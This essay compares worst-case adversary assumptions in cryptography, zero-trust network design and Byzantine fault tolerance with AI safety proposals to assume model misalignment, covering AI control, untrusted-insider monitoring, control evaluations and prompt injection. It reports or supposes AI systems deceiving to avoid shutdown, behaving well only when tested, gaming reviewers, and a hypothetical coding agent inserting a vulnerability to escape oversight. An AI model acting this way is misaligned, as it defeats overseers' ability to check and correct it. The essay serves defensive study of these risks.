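# Worst-case adversary assumptions in security and fault-tolerance engineering as a precedent for assuming AI misalignment

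## What the three conventions assume and how AI safety has borrowed them

Engineers who build secure or fault-tolerant systems often design for the worst case. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works. Network defenders assume that an intruder has already got in. Redundant computers carry spare copies of a part so that the system survives a breakdown, and their builders assume that a broken part can do anything. None of these engineers first estimates how likely the assumption is to be true.

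Some researchers and government agencies working on AI safety now reason similarly. They plan safeguards as if an AI system might work against the people running it or, in the stronger versions, as if it had harmful goals of its own, without first estimating how likely this is. Some cite security practice as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on what the older fields assume, which takes a few terms to explain.

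### Adversaries, threat models and stipulations

An adversary is an agent, real or assumed, that chooses its actions to defeat a system's protection. A storm can also wreck a guard post, but an adversary can wait until the guard is asleep. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three official definitions of *adversary*, which differ on who can qualify. The first includes only people, groups, organisations and governments that do harm or intend to. The other two use the word "entity", one for something that works to defeat the protections on information and the other for something that tries to guess or influence the output of a random bit generator. A computer program could fit either of these two definitions.

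A threat model describes who might attack a system, and with what knowledge, access, abilities and aims. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) is a manual for people who write internet standards. It explains that designers use a threat model to identify the threats they plan to defend against and to rule others out of scope, since a determined enough attacker can beat nearly any system. In their own model of the internet, Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker controls almost all of the channel between two computers, and so can read, delete or alter any packet of data, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. They also assume that neither computer has been compromised, which puts that threat out of scope.

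Rescorla and Korver give no probability for either half of that model. They defend the second half on the grounds that protecting an exchange is "extraordinarily difficult" when an attacker controls one end, not on the grounds that compromised computers are rare. They add that a good protocol can still limit the damage. Designers therefore choose what to trust and what to distrust in a threat model partly by what they can defend against.

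Assumptions of this kind are stipulations, which designers take as given without estimating how likely they are. Risk assessment normally does estimate likelihood. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but it finds no agreed probability for one much-discussed harm, AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. According to the report, this harm requires that AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, that they have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

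An engineer who assumes that a system is misaligned doesn't have to settle whether it is inclined to misbehave, and can concentrate on what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Experts' disagreement about that inclination then no longer delays the design, but it matters again as soon as somebody has to decide how much money and convenience the design is worth.

A misaligned AI system, as the term is used here, has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend and that would lead it to cause harm. Such goals can arise without anyone intending them. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers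 taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It would be odd to call this agent an adversary, but the case of the persuasive systems is less clear, because what they learned did work against the people checking them.

### What each assumption fixes

The engineering conventions stipulate different things, and none of them stipulates what the AI assumption does.

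| Assumption | What it fixes | What the designer takes as given | What the designer goes on trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerckhoffs's principle | The enemy's knowledge | The enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key | The secrecy of the key, and the people who hold it |
| Assume breach | The attacker's position | An attacker already has a foothold somewhere in the network | The checks between one part of the network and the next |
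| Byzantine fault tolerance | A faulty part's behaviour | Up to f of the system's n parts may do anything, including telling different parts different things | The other n − f parts |
| Stipulated AI misalignment | The AI system's goals | This AI system has goals that would lead it to cause harm | The controls, monitors and people around the system |

Kerckhoffs's principle presupposes an enemy, but that enemy is an outsider, and the principle concerns only how much the outsider knows. Assume breach supposes that an outsider has already got in, without specifying which machine or account is compromised. A Byzantine fault doesn't require an enemy. For example, a sensor has a Byzantine fault if a loose connection makes it report different altitudes to different computers. Unlike these three conventions, an assumption of AI misalignment attributes harmful intent to a specific part that the system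 relies on, usually the part that does the system's main work.

The closest parallel in ordinary security is zero trust, a network design that trusts no user, device or location by default and checks every request. Withholding trust is weaker than assuming hostility. A bank that asks every customer for identification does not believe they are all impostors. Often the difference has no practical effect, because the same safeguard stops both careless and malicious users.

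A long run of correct requests is some reason to rely on a program whose only suspected fault is carelessness. It is a much weaker reason if the program has hostile goals and can tell when people are checking, because such a program would behave well under inspection and do harm later. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so this is plausible. A designer who assumes hostile goals therefore cannot give past behaviour as much weight as the operator of a zero-trust network can.

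A Byzantine fault-tolerant design does cover hostile goals without mentioning them, at least in the behaviour of the f faulty parts, because a part that may do anything may do whatever a hostile part would do. This is probably the best link between the older practice and the newer one. But the protection comes from the other n − f parts, and the designer never has to say which parts are faulty.

### From unexpected behaviour to the untrusted insider

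The mildest version of the AI assumption comes from governments. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers systems that plan and take actions towards a goal without continuous human intervention. It advises organisations that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they should assume these systems "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

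Unexpected behaviour is a broad category, and most of the agencies' examples don't involve a hostile AI. In one, an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. In another, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs patches to apply one and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't authorised to make the request, but the agent can write anywhere in the file system and does both. Narrower permissions would have stopped it from changing the logs.

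Even under the heading "Rogue agents", the Australian Signals Directorate lists ways an attacker can take control of an agent, such as stealing credentials or tampering with the supply chain. It also notes that some AI systems have shown they can deceive strategically, for instance by misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown, but its advice does not depend on this.

The agencies also pair this general assumption with an ordinary risk assessment, telling operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In a further notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that organisations should not assume that these systems will always behave as intended. This advice is close to zero trust, but noticeably weaker than assuming that the systems have bad goals.

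Rescorla (2026), one of the two engineers behind the 2003 internet guidelines, goes further than the agencies, replacing their "may" with "will". *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, describes it as current best practice to assume that the model will misbehave and to try to limit the damage it can do. Part of the reason is that AI models are less predictable than ordinary software, whose programmers at least try to specify its behaviour directly. A trained model can go wrong on an input very similar to its training examples, and many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so good behaviour in testing does not rule out bad behaviour later.

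Rescorla recommends treating the model in an agent as "maximally malicious". Designers can apply this advice because the model itself only produces text. To act, it produces a structured request, which a separate program, the agent wrapper, carries out using the agent's tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox, or perhaps the ability to run any command on the user's computer. If the designer assumes the worst about the text, the possible damage depends mostly on what the tools allow, which the designer can list and cut back.

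Rescorla defends the assumption on the grounds that it covers several problems at once. An agent can act against its operator's interests because the model or its provider is malicious, because the model makes an error or receives a poorly phrased instruction, or because an outsider has planted instructions in something the model reads (prompt injection). Nobody yet knows how to prevent errors or prompt injection completely. But a malicious model could do anything with its tools that a mistaken or manipulated one could, so limits that work against a malicious model also work in the other cases.

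This argument does not require believing that the model is malicious, or even that it has goals. "Maximally malicious" sets an upper limit on the behaviour a designer plans for, much as "arbitrary" does in the definition of a Byzantine fault. Rescorla concedes that an agent's powers are what make it useful, so a designer who guards against more malice than there is gives up usefulness for no benefit. "Best practice" may also overstate how settled the approach is, given that Rescorla elsewhere describes best practices for agentic systems as still rapidly developing.

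Rescorla and Korver's 2003 model assumed that the attacker was on the network and that the computers at either end were uncompromised. An AI agent on a user's machine runs at one of those ends, where it reads what arrives over the network and acts with the user's authority. Under Rescorla's newer assumption, a part of the system that the 2003 model trusted is now suspect.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing,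 to reduce the risk from them drastically. Calling an AI system an adversary therefore both describes the system and places the problem in the engineering tradition of planning for attacks rather than testing for errors.

In a hypothetical case described by Shah and colleagues, developers train an AI system to write code and reward it according to how many of its changes go into use. It learns the goal of getting changes deployed rather than writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. As the developers gain confidence, they give it more permissions and less oversight, and it then inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no oversight. By that stage, Shah and colleagues write, it is in an adversarial relationship with its overseers. Their definition of misalignment also covers an assistant that agrees with whatever its user seems to think and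 a loan system biased against minority groups, though neither is trying to get past anyone's defences.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the intended goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model like an untrusted insider, meaning a person or program whose authorised access could be used to do harm. The measures for this come from corporate security: access control, logging, auditing, and systems that flag unusual behaviour. Some of them may suit AI systems better than employees. A coding agent might manage with read-only internet access and a short list of sites where it may write, but a human software engineer does too many different things to work that way.

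The stipulation is also the basis for a test that Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation. A red team (people who play the attacker) prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless substitute for real harm, then observes how far the model gets. The testers do not have to find out whether the model is misaligned, because they supply the bad intent themselves.

Shah and colleagues suppose that training has failed and ask what would still prevent harm, without predicting that it will fail. Some harms would be too large to wait until they happen, so they want to anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely". They accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and they call their views on security mechanisms for misaligned AI particularly tentative.

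In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a Google DeepMind plan from July 2026, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues justify a worst-case threat model by citing standard practice in cybersecurity, though they say they do not expect untrusted models to be maximally adversarial. An appeal to standard practice is only as strong as the reasons behind the practice, and engineers worked out those reasons for ciphers, networks and redundant computers. Why did the three conventions become standard, and do the same reasons hold when a designer makes an assumption about what an AI system wants?

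## Kerckhoffs's principle: assuming the enemy knows the system

Kerckhoffs's principle dates from January 1883, when a French military journal published the first half of Auguste Kerckhoffs's long article *La cryptographie militaire*. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, surveyed the ciphers of the day, showed how to break many of them, and asked what kind of cipher a whole army could use.

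### An army with too many codebooks

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–1871 was the first major European conflict in which armies used the telegraph extensively. Officers in the field had to learn secret codes, and Géraud-Stewart and Naccache explain in *A French cipher from the late 19th century* (2020) that each officer who learned them added to the risk that someone might defect and reveal them. An enemy could break almost any code of the period after learning how it worked. The French military therefore wanted codes that were simple enough to teach widely and would stay secure even if the enemy learned the method.

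Kerckhoffs himself argued that if too many people held the secret, any engagement in which one of them took part could give it away. His argument did not rely on defectors. He wrote that there was no need to conjure up "imaginary phantoms" or to doubt the honesty of clerks and junior staff. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake two towns.

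Kerckhoffs's argument rests on the risk of exposure. If each engagement carries a 2 per cent chance of losing a codebook, the chance that the method is still secret after 100 engagements is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, even if nobody is disloyal. Kerckhoffs could therefore assume the worst about what the enemy knows without assuming the worst about the people on his own side. An engineer who stipulates that an AI system has harmful goals is assuming the worst about their own side, which Kerckhoffs thought unnecessary.

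Secrecy also made ciphers less useful. Because only a few people could know the method, the French army largely confined ciphers to its commanders-in-chief, although General Lewal wanted every commander of a column or post to have one. Kerckhoffs considered this the main defect of existing systems.

He set out six requirements for a military cipher:

1. It should be practically, if not mathematically, unbreakable.
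2. It should not require secrecy, and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble.
3. Its users should be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It should work by telegraph.
5. One person should be able to carry and operate it.
6. It should be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement is what people now call Kerckhoffs's principle. It says that a cipher's security must not depend on hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines used for enciphering, though the key stays secret. The principle does not oblige anyone to publish a cipher, but Kerckhoffs wanted the method taught openly in military schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it. He thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer of the blunders that give away keys.

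Some experts disagreed, arguing that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher only has to resist for that long. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer. Besides, a codebreaker who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key.

Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget that the principle depends on being able to replace the key. An army that loses a key can choose another, whereas replacing a lost method means finding a new one and retraining everybody. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the idea to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible source of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs called replacement essential,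 but warned against relying on it amid the upheavals of a long campaign.

### Shannon's reasons

The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle a theoretical basis. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and is best known for information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Diffie (2015) writes in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that Shannon's work on ciphers came first, in a 1945 technical report. In the published version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the system and gives several reasons for doing so.

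Shannon's first reason for the assumption is that it makes the problem "mathematically tractable". He defines a secrecy system as a set of ways to transform a message, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. The enemy knows all of this but not which key the sender chose. One can then measure security by calculating how much an intercepted message changes the enemy's beliefs about what the sender wrote.

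An enemy who knows exactly how a secrecy system works can still learn nothing from an intercepted message. Suppose a message can only be "yes" or "no", and the enemy thinks "yes" is 70 per cent likely. The key is the toss of a fair coin. On heads the sender transmits the true answer, and on tails the opposite. If the enemy intercepts a "yes", either the answer was "yes" and the coin fell heads (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), or the answer was "no" and it fell tails (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The chance that the true answer is "yes" is therefore 0.35 ÷ 0.50, still 70 per cent. Shannon calls this perfect secrecy and proves that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If the coin fell heads nine times in ten, and the enemy knew that too, the same "yes" would raise the enemy's estimate to about 95 per cent.

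Tractability is a good reason to adopt an assumption in a theory, but it isn't evidence about real enemies. Shannon expected readers to object that codebreakers often don't know what system they face, and he answered that assuming they do is "pessimistic and hence safe". An enemy who knows the system can do everything an ignorant one can, so a cipher that withstands the informed enemy also withstands the ignorant one. This pessimism is limited, because Shannon's model also assumes that the enemy cannot intercept the key, which travels by a separate route such as a messenger.

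Shannon also called the assumption "in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Neither he nor Kerckhoffs put a number on the likelihood of discovery, but both thought it high, so cryptographers had a rough idea of how likely their worst case was when they adopted it.

Shannon's last reason is a comparison with the theory of games, recently set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which assumes that the opponent "finds out" a player's strategy. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who always shows heads loses once the opponent finds out. A player who tosses the coin each time can announce this beforehand, because the opponent still can't predict the next toss. The cipher corresponds to the strategy and the key to the result of the toss.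 Shannon wrote that in both cases the assumption sharply defines what the opponent knows. The comparison suits ciphers well because the codebreaker gains exactly what the sender loses.

### What hiding the type of cipher is worth

Shannon had another answer to the charge that it is unrealistic to assume the enemy knows the system. He argued that the assumption concedes much less than it seems to. Suppose a codebreaker can't tell whether an intercepted message uses a substitution cipher, which replaces letters, or a transposition cipher, which rearranges them. Shannon treats the choice of type as part of the key. The enemy then knows the whole system, which is now "one of these types, with some key", but is still uncertain about both the type and the rest of the key.

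This makes it possible to measure how much security a hidden design adds. Cryptographers measure uncertainty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. If the enemy cannot tell which of eight equally likely types is in use, the defender gains log₂(8) = 3 bits. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so hiding it among eight types gives the enemy 8 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹³¹ combinations to try, and an exhaustive search takes eight times as long. A defender who publishes the design can get the same increase by making the key 3 bits longer.

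The gain is smaller if the enemy can guess the type. With one type at 65 per cent and seven others at 5 per cent each, the average uncertainty falls to about 1.9 bits. Even a million equally likely designs would add only about 20 bits.

Hiding the type of cipher also helps little when the enemy is short of intercepted text. Shannon estimated how many letters a codebreaker needs before only one solution fits by dividing the size of the key (in decimal digits) by the redundancy of the language, which is about 0.7 digits per letter for English. If the cipher could be any of eight types, hiding the type effectively adds log₁₀(8) ≈ 0.9 digits to the key, so the enemy needs about 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 more letters.

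The calculation assumes that the enemy can list the candidates. A completely new design might be on nobody's list, and Shannon granted that the enemy could not assign it a probability without first discovering it. For this case he relied on the expectation that the enemy would eventually discover it. The 3 bits are also more fragile than the bits of the key, because every user of the cipher shares them. Stealing one person's key exposes that person's messages, but learning the cipher type permanently removes the 3 bits for everyone.

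The mathematics of keys lets a cipher designer assume the worst about what the enemy knows while giving up almost nothing. There is no guarantee that AI developers would give up as little by assuming the worst about a system's goals.

### Secret ciphers that came to light

Later history gives some evidence on Shannon's forecast. Several industries put secret ciphers into millions of devices, and outsiders recovered them.

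GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that European networks adopted in 1991, encrypted calls with a secret cipher called A5/1. An outline of the design leaked in 1994, and in 1999 researchers worked out the full algorithm from a phone. Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner soon described an attack that, after a large preparatory computation, could find the key in about a second from two minutes of the cipher's output. A5/2, a deliberately weaker version, was even easier to break. A stronger replacement was ready by 2002, but many networks kept A5/1 for another decade or so because changing it meant upgrading handsets and base stations. Networks could easily change keys, but this did not help because the flaw was in the cipher itself.

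MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip that went on sale in 1994 and was used in millions of transport tickets and building passes, including London's Oyster card. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented much of its secret cipher, which they and colleagues had reconstructed partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the complete design in 2008. The cipher's key was only 48 bits long, and other flaws let the team extract it without trying every possible key. They needed only one or two login attempts with a genuine card reader and less than a second on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop publication, but the court refused.

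Police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators in many countries use TETRA, a 1995 radio standard whose ciphers were long kept secret. In July 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted them from a commercially available radio. One of them, TEA1, took an 80-bit key but reduced it internally to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to search in minutes. Later that year the European standards body responsible for TETRA decided to publish the algorithms.

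We can't infer from these three cases how often secret ciphers are discovered, because a cipher that stayed secret would not be among them. Secrecy can keep a design from public researchers for a long time, about 28 years for TETRA. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether a government had recovered the designs earlier.

These cases show a drawback of secrecy that Shannon's 3 bits don't measure. While outsiders could not examine TEA1, its buyers had no independent way to learn that it discarded 48 of its 80 key bits. Keeping a design secret adds a little to the enemy's work but may hide a flaw that removes nearly all of it. A design that outsiders can examine may still be weak. Commercial versions of the Enigma cipher machine had been on sale for years before German forces used it in the Second World War, and Allied codebreakers still read its messages.

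### The indistinguishability game

Perfect secrecy needs too much key for most uses, since the key has to carry as much uncertainty as all the messages it protects. Modern cryptographers usually settle for making a cipher too laborious to break. Stinson (1995), in the textbook *Cryptography*, calls this computational security and measures it by the effort the best attack requires. To turn the idea into something they can prove theorems about, cryptographers describe an attack as a game between an attacker and a referee. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed the underlying idea in the early 1980s. A common version goes as follows:

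1. The referee chooses a key at random and keeps it secret. The attacker knows the encryption algorithm in full.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two different messages of equal length.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may request more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages the referee picked.

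An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. The attacker's *advantage* is therefore how far its chance of being right differs from one half:

advantage = | P(correct guess) − ½ |

An advantage of zero means the attacker does no better than random guessing, and an advantage of one half means the attacker always guesses correctly.

The game exposes flaws that a casual test would miss. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same encrypted text. The attacker can ask for the encryption of the first message in step 2, compare it with what arrives in step 4, and win every time without finding the key. To pass, a cipher has to mix fresh randomness into each encryption. The attacker can also choose each request based on the previous answers, so the game covers attackers who adapt.

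A cipher counts as secure if no attacker that takes at most *t* steps has an advantage greater than some small ε. In the theoretical version, the attacker's time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the key (as its square or its cube, say), and the advantage must shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial. The definition doesn't specify the attacker's methods, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether the enemy will look for repeated letters or exploit a trick nobody has thought of yet.

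Cryptographers can't test every possible attacker, so they show instead that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as breaking a standard component of the cipher. For most practical ciphers, the guarantee therefore depends on an unproved belief that this other problem is hard.

The bound in the definition concerns what happens once an attacker is playing. The attacker is present from the first step, and nothing in the game represents the chance that one turns up. For a single opportunity to attack, the full risk is

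P(break) = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack)

and the mathematics limits only the second factor. An attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys, roughly a million billion billion, has a chance of 2⁸⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ of hitting on a particular 128-bit key, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Whether the chance of an attack is 1 per cent or 100 per cent, the chance of losing the key this way is at most 1 in 280 trillion. The designer can ignore the first factor because the second is so small that the first cannot change the decision.

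Cryptographers can leave out the probability of attack partly because their defences, within the security game, are extremely good. With a weaker defence, that probability matters. If a safeguard stops nine attacks in ten, the overall risk is 0.1 per cent when the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and 10 per cent when an attack is certain. Someone deciding whether to accept that risk would want to know which figure was closer to the truth.

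### Attackers who ignore the rules

Banks sometimes post keys to the wrong address, which the referee in the game never does. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) presents evidence of what followed. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, had been retained as an expert by the plaintiffs in a large British lawsuit over disputed cash machine withdrawals. For the research, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, gathered statements from victims, and searched the literature.

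The cash machines of the time largely followed Kerckhoffs's principle. A bank typically encrypted the customer's account number with a published algorithm and a secret key, then derived the four-digit PIN from the result. Designers worried about an enemy with the skills of a government codebreaking agency, but most of the frauds needed no such skill. A bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and took £8,600 in 43 withdrawals. Two men in Winchester watched customers type their PINs, then copied the account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank cards. A programming error at one small institution gave all its customers the same PIN.

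Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that most worried equipment makers, and found that only two had led to losses. Both could equally be classed as mistakes in deploying the equipment. Anderson concluded that designers had concentrated on what could possibly happen rather than on what was likely to. They had assumed the worst about criminals' mathematical ability, but had also assumed that banks would have the expertise to install the equipment properly or would hire someone who did.

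The strength of the encryption may partly explain why thieves chose easier methods, since nobody would have bothered to watch people's fingers if the PINs had been easy to calculate. But Anderson cites an estimate by researchers at a Canadian bank that finding one of the keys that protected PINs travelling between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time, which organised crime could easily afford. Anderson's evidence suggests that thieves had not done this, presumably because they had cheaper options. That evidence is limited because it covers only frauds that somebody noticed and comes from an expert working for one side of a lawsuit. Still, a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency, after hearing Anderson speak in 1993, agreed that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

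Anderson's findings do not count against Kerckhoffs's principle, and some of the banks' losses came from breaking it. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a fourteen-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and thefts began three years later. Kerckhoffs had warned about this danger, a secret method known to too many people. The banks stopped the losses by disabling the feature. Anderson also did not think designers could safely ignore attacks that had not yet happened. In many countries, organised criminals left cash machines alone for years and then began to target them, with dramatic effect.

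Anderson objected to how designers spent their effort. If clerks cause most of the losses, a stronger cipher will prevent few of them. Anderson wanted security engineers to work more like the builders of safety-critical systems, who list every known way a system can fail, including all relevant past accidents, and check that people with ordinary training can operate it.

Machine learning researchers later met a related problem in adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a trained model err, such as a picture altered so that an image-recognition program mislabels it. By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences under much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, by a mathematical measure of distance, and the defender tries to withstand the worst change within that limit. Many of the papers presented this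 as a security problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling example.

Real attackers have more freedom. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture to get past copyright filters, because their viewers don't mind. A common motivating example in the defence papers was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

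The attackers in these papers were therefore worst-case only within an unrealistic limit, since they could search for the most damaging small change but could not make a large one. Gilmer and colleagues tested larger changes on the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its limit on the size of changes. When they altered the background freely and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, typically within about six tries. A guarantee against every attacker in a class does not cover attackers outside it. The indistinguishability game has this limit too, but its rules at least let the attacker choose the messages.

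All of this is compatible with worst-case reasoning. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to base their rules on attackers that a real system might face. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that studying small changes is still useful as basic research, whatever its value for security.

Their other complaint is about cost. Many of the defences made models worse at classifying ordinary images, so users paid for the protection even when nobody was attacking. Goodfellow gives an example in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The threshold follows from a simple comparison. Let *p* be the share of the time that attackers are present, *c* the error that the defence adds when they are absent, and *r* the error it removes when they are present. The defence is worthwhile when

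*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

A threshold of 7.1 per cent means that *r* is about 13 times *c*. Even a defence that removes 13 errors under attack for each one it adds in normal use is a bad choice if attacks are rare enough. Goodfellow thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present, so anyone choosing between the two models has to estimate how often attackers will be present.

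## Assume-breach design: assuming an attacker is already inside

People who defend large computer networks assume that an attacker is always present. They call this rule "assume breach" and usually put it into practice through zero trust. They adopted it largely because they had come to believe it was true.

### From the firewall to a federal mandate

Companies used to protect their networks with a firewall that checked traffic at the edge, while the machines inside trusted one another. According to NIST's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity*, this was a sound strategy when staff worked on office computers and everything they needed was on the same internal network.

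By the early 2000s, laptops, contractors and outside services had made it hard to tell where a company's network ended. A group of corporate security chiefs formed the Jericho Forum, which from about 2004 promoted "de-perimeterisation", the idea that companies should protect data wherever it goes instead of trying to keep it inside a network perimeter. In an account of the forum, Microsoft recalls one security chief's remark that a multinational's network had become a miniature internet, with hundreds of thousands of devices connected at all hours. Being connected to such a network was therefore little evidence that a machine was safe.

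The NSA reached a similar position because of intruders. On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed its work on protecting national security networks, told a conference that the agency had to build systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Plunkett also expected the most sophisticated of them to go unnoticed, Fox News reported. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, told the same audience that an inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every important one. McConnell by then worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with an interest in selling security. Still, both speakers thought that intruders had got in or would get in, and were not merely stipulating it.

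The conference took place just after WikiLeaks began publishing some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, which Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied from a classified network she already had access to. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, blamed a system that let anyone on the secure network read everything, so an analyst at a base in Iraq could open messages about Russia. Rash wanted networks divided into compartments so that a breach would expose only one limited set of data.

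In the same year, John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust". In his report, he compared the usual corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre.

The US government moved towards assume-breach design after a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. Attackers logged in with a contractor's password and then moved from one system to another. They were inside for at least 14 months before the breach became public in 2015. They took the personnel files of 4.2 million employees and background-check information on 21 million people, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. NIST calls the breach a wake-up call. Federal technology officers set up a zero trust steering group in 2018,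 which led to NIST's guidance, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published in August 2020.

In December 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in a routine update to SolarWinds's network management software. About 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, had installed it. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to plan a move to zero trust, and a White House memorandum of January 2022 gave them until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals.

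### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues tell designers that every device should act as if an attacker is present on the organisation's own network. To see what this involves, suppose an employee in human resources opens a work laptop and tries to look up a record in the staff database. In one common arrangement, Rose and colleagues explain, the request goes through these steps:

1. A small program on the laptop sends the request to a *policy administrator*, which passes it to a *policy engine*, the component that decides.
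2. The engine checks who is asking. This should take more than a password, such as a password and a code from a separate device.
3. It checks the laptop. The organisation should recognise the machine, and its software should be approved and up to date.
4. It compares these results with the policy for that database, along with the time, the location, the employee's usual behaviour and current reports of attacks. Unless the policy allows the request, the engine refuses it.
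5. If the engine approves, the policy administrator opens an encrypted channel from the laptop to a gateway in front of the database. The employee gets the least access the task requires, perhaps to read records but not delete them, and the channel leads nowhere else.
6. The system logs the request and the decision. It can repeat the checks during the session, and it closes the channel when the work ends or something looks wrong.

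Under the older design, the employee could have logged in once and then reached much of the network. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint mingles in the boarding area and is considered trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protecting, which keeps the trusted area behind it small.

The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) describes how zero trust would handle different attacks. A thief who uses a stolen password on an unknown computer fails the device check. An attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop passes both the identity and device checks, and can do whatever the employee is allowed to do. The remaining protections are the limits on the employee's access, the barriers between parts of the network, and the chance that someone notices odd behaviour in the logs. The NSA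 accepts that some compromise occurs in this case and aims to keep the damage small. If malicious code arrives in a legitimate update, as in the SolarWinds attack, a rule that blocks all connections except approved ones would probably stop the code from contacting the attackers.

In the NSA's wording, the design assumes that a user's credentials and device are malicious "until proven otherwise", so each successful check lifts the suspicion for one session. A designer who assumes that an AI system has harmful goals can't lift that suspicion with the same checks, because passwords and software versions are evidence only of who or what is making a request. An AI system with harmful goals could pass them all without faking anything.

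### A probability already near one

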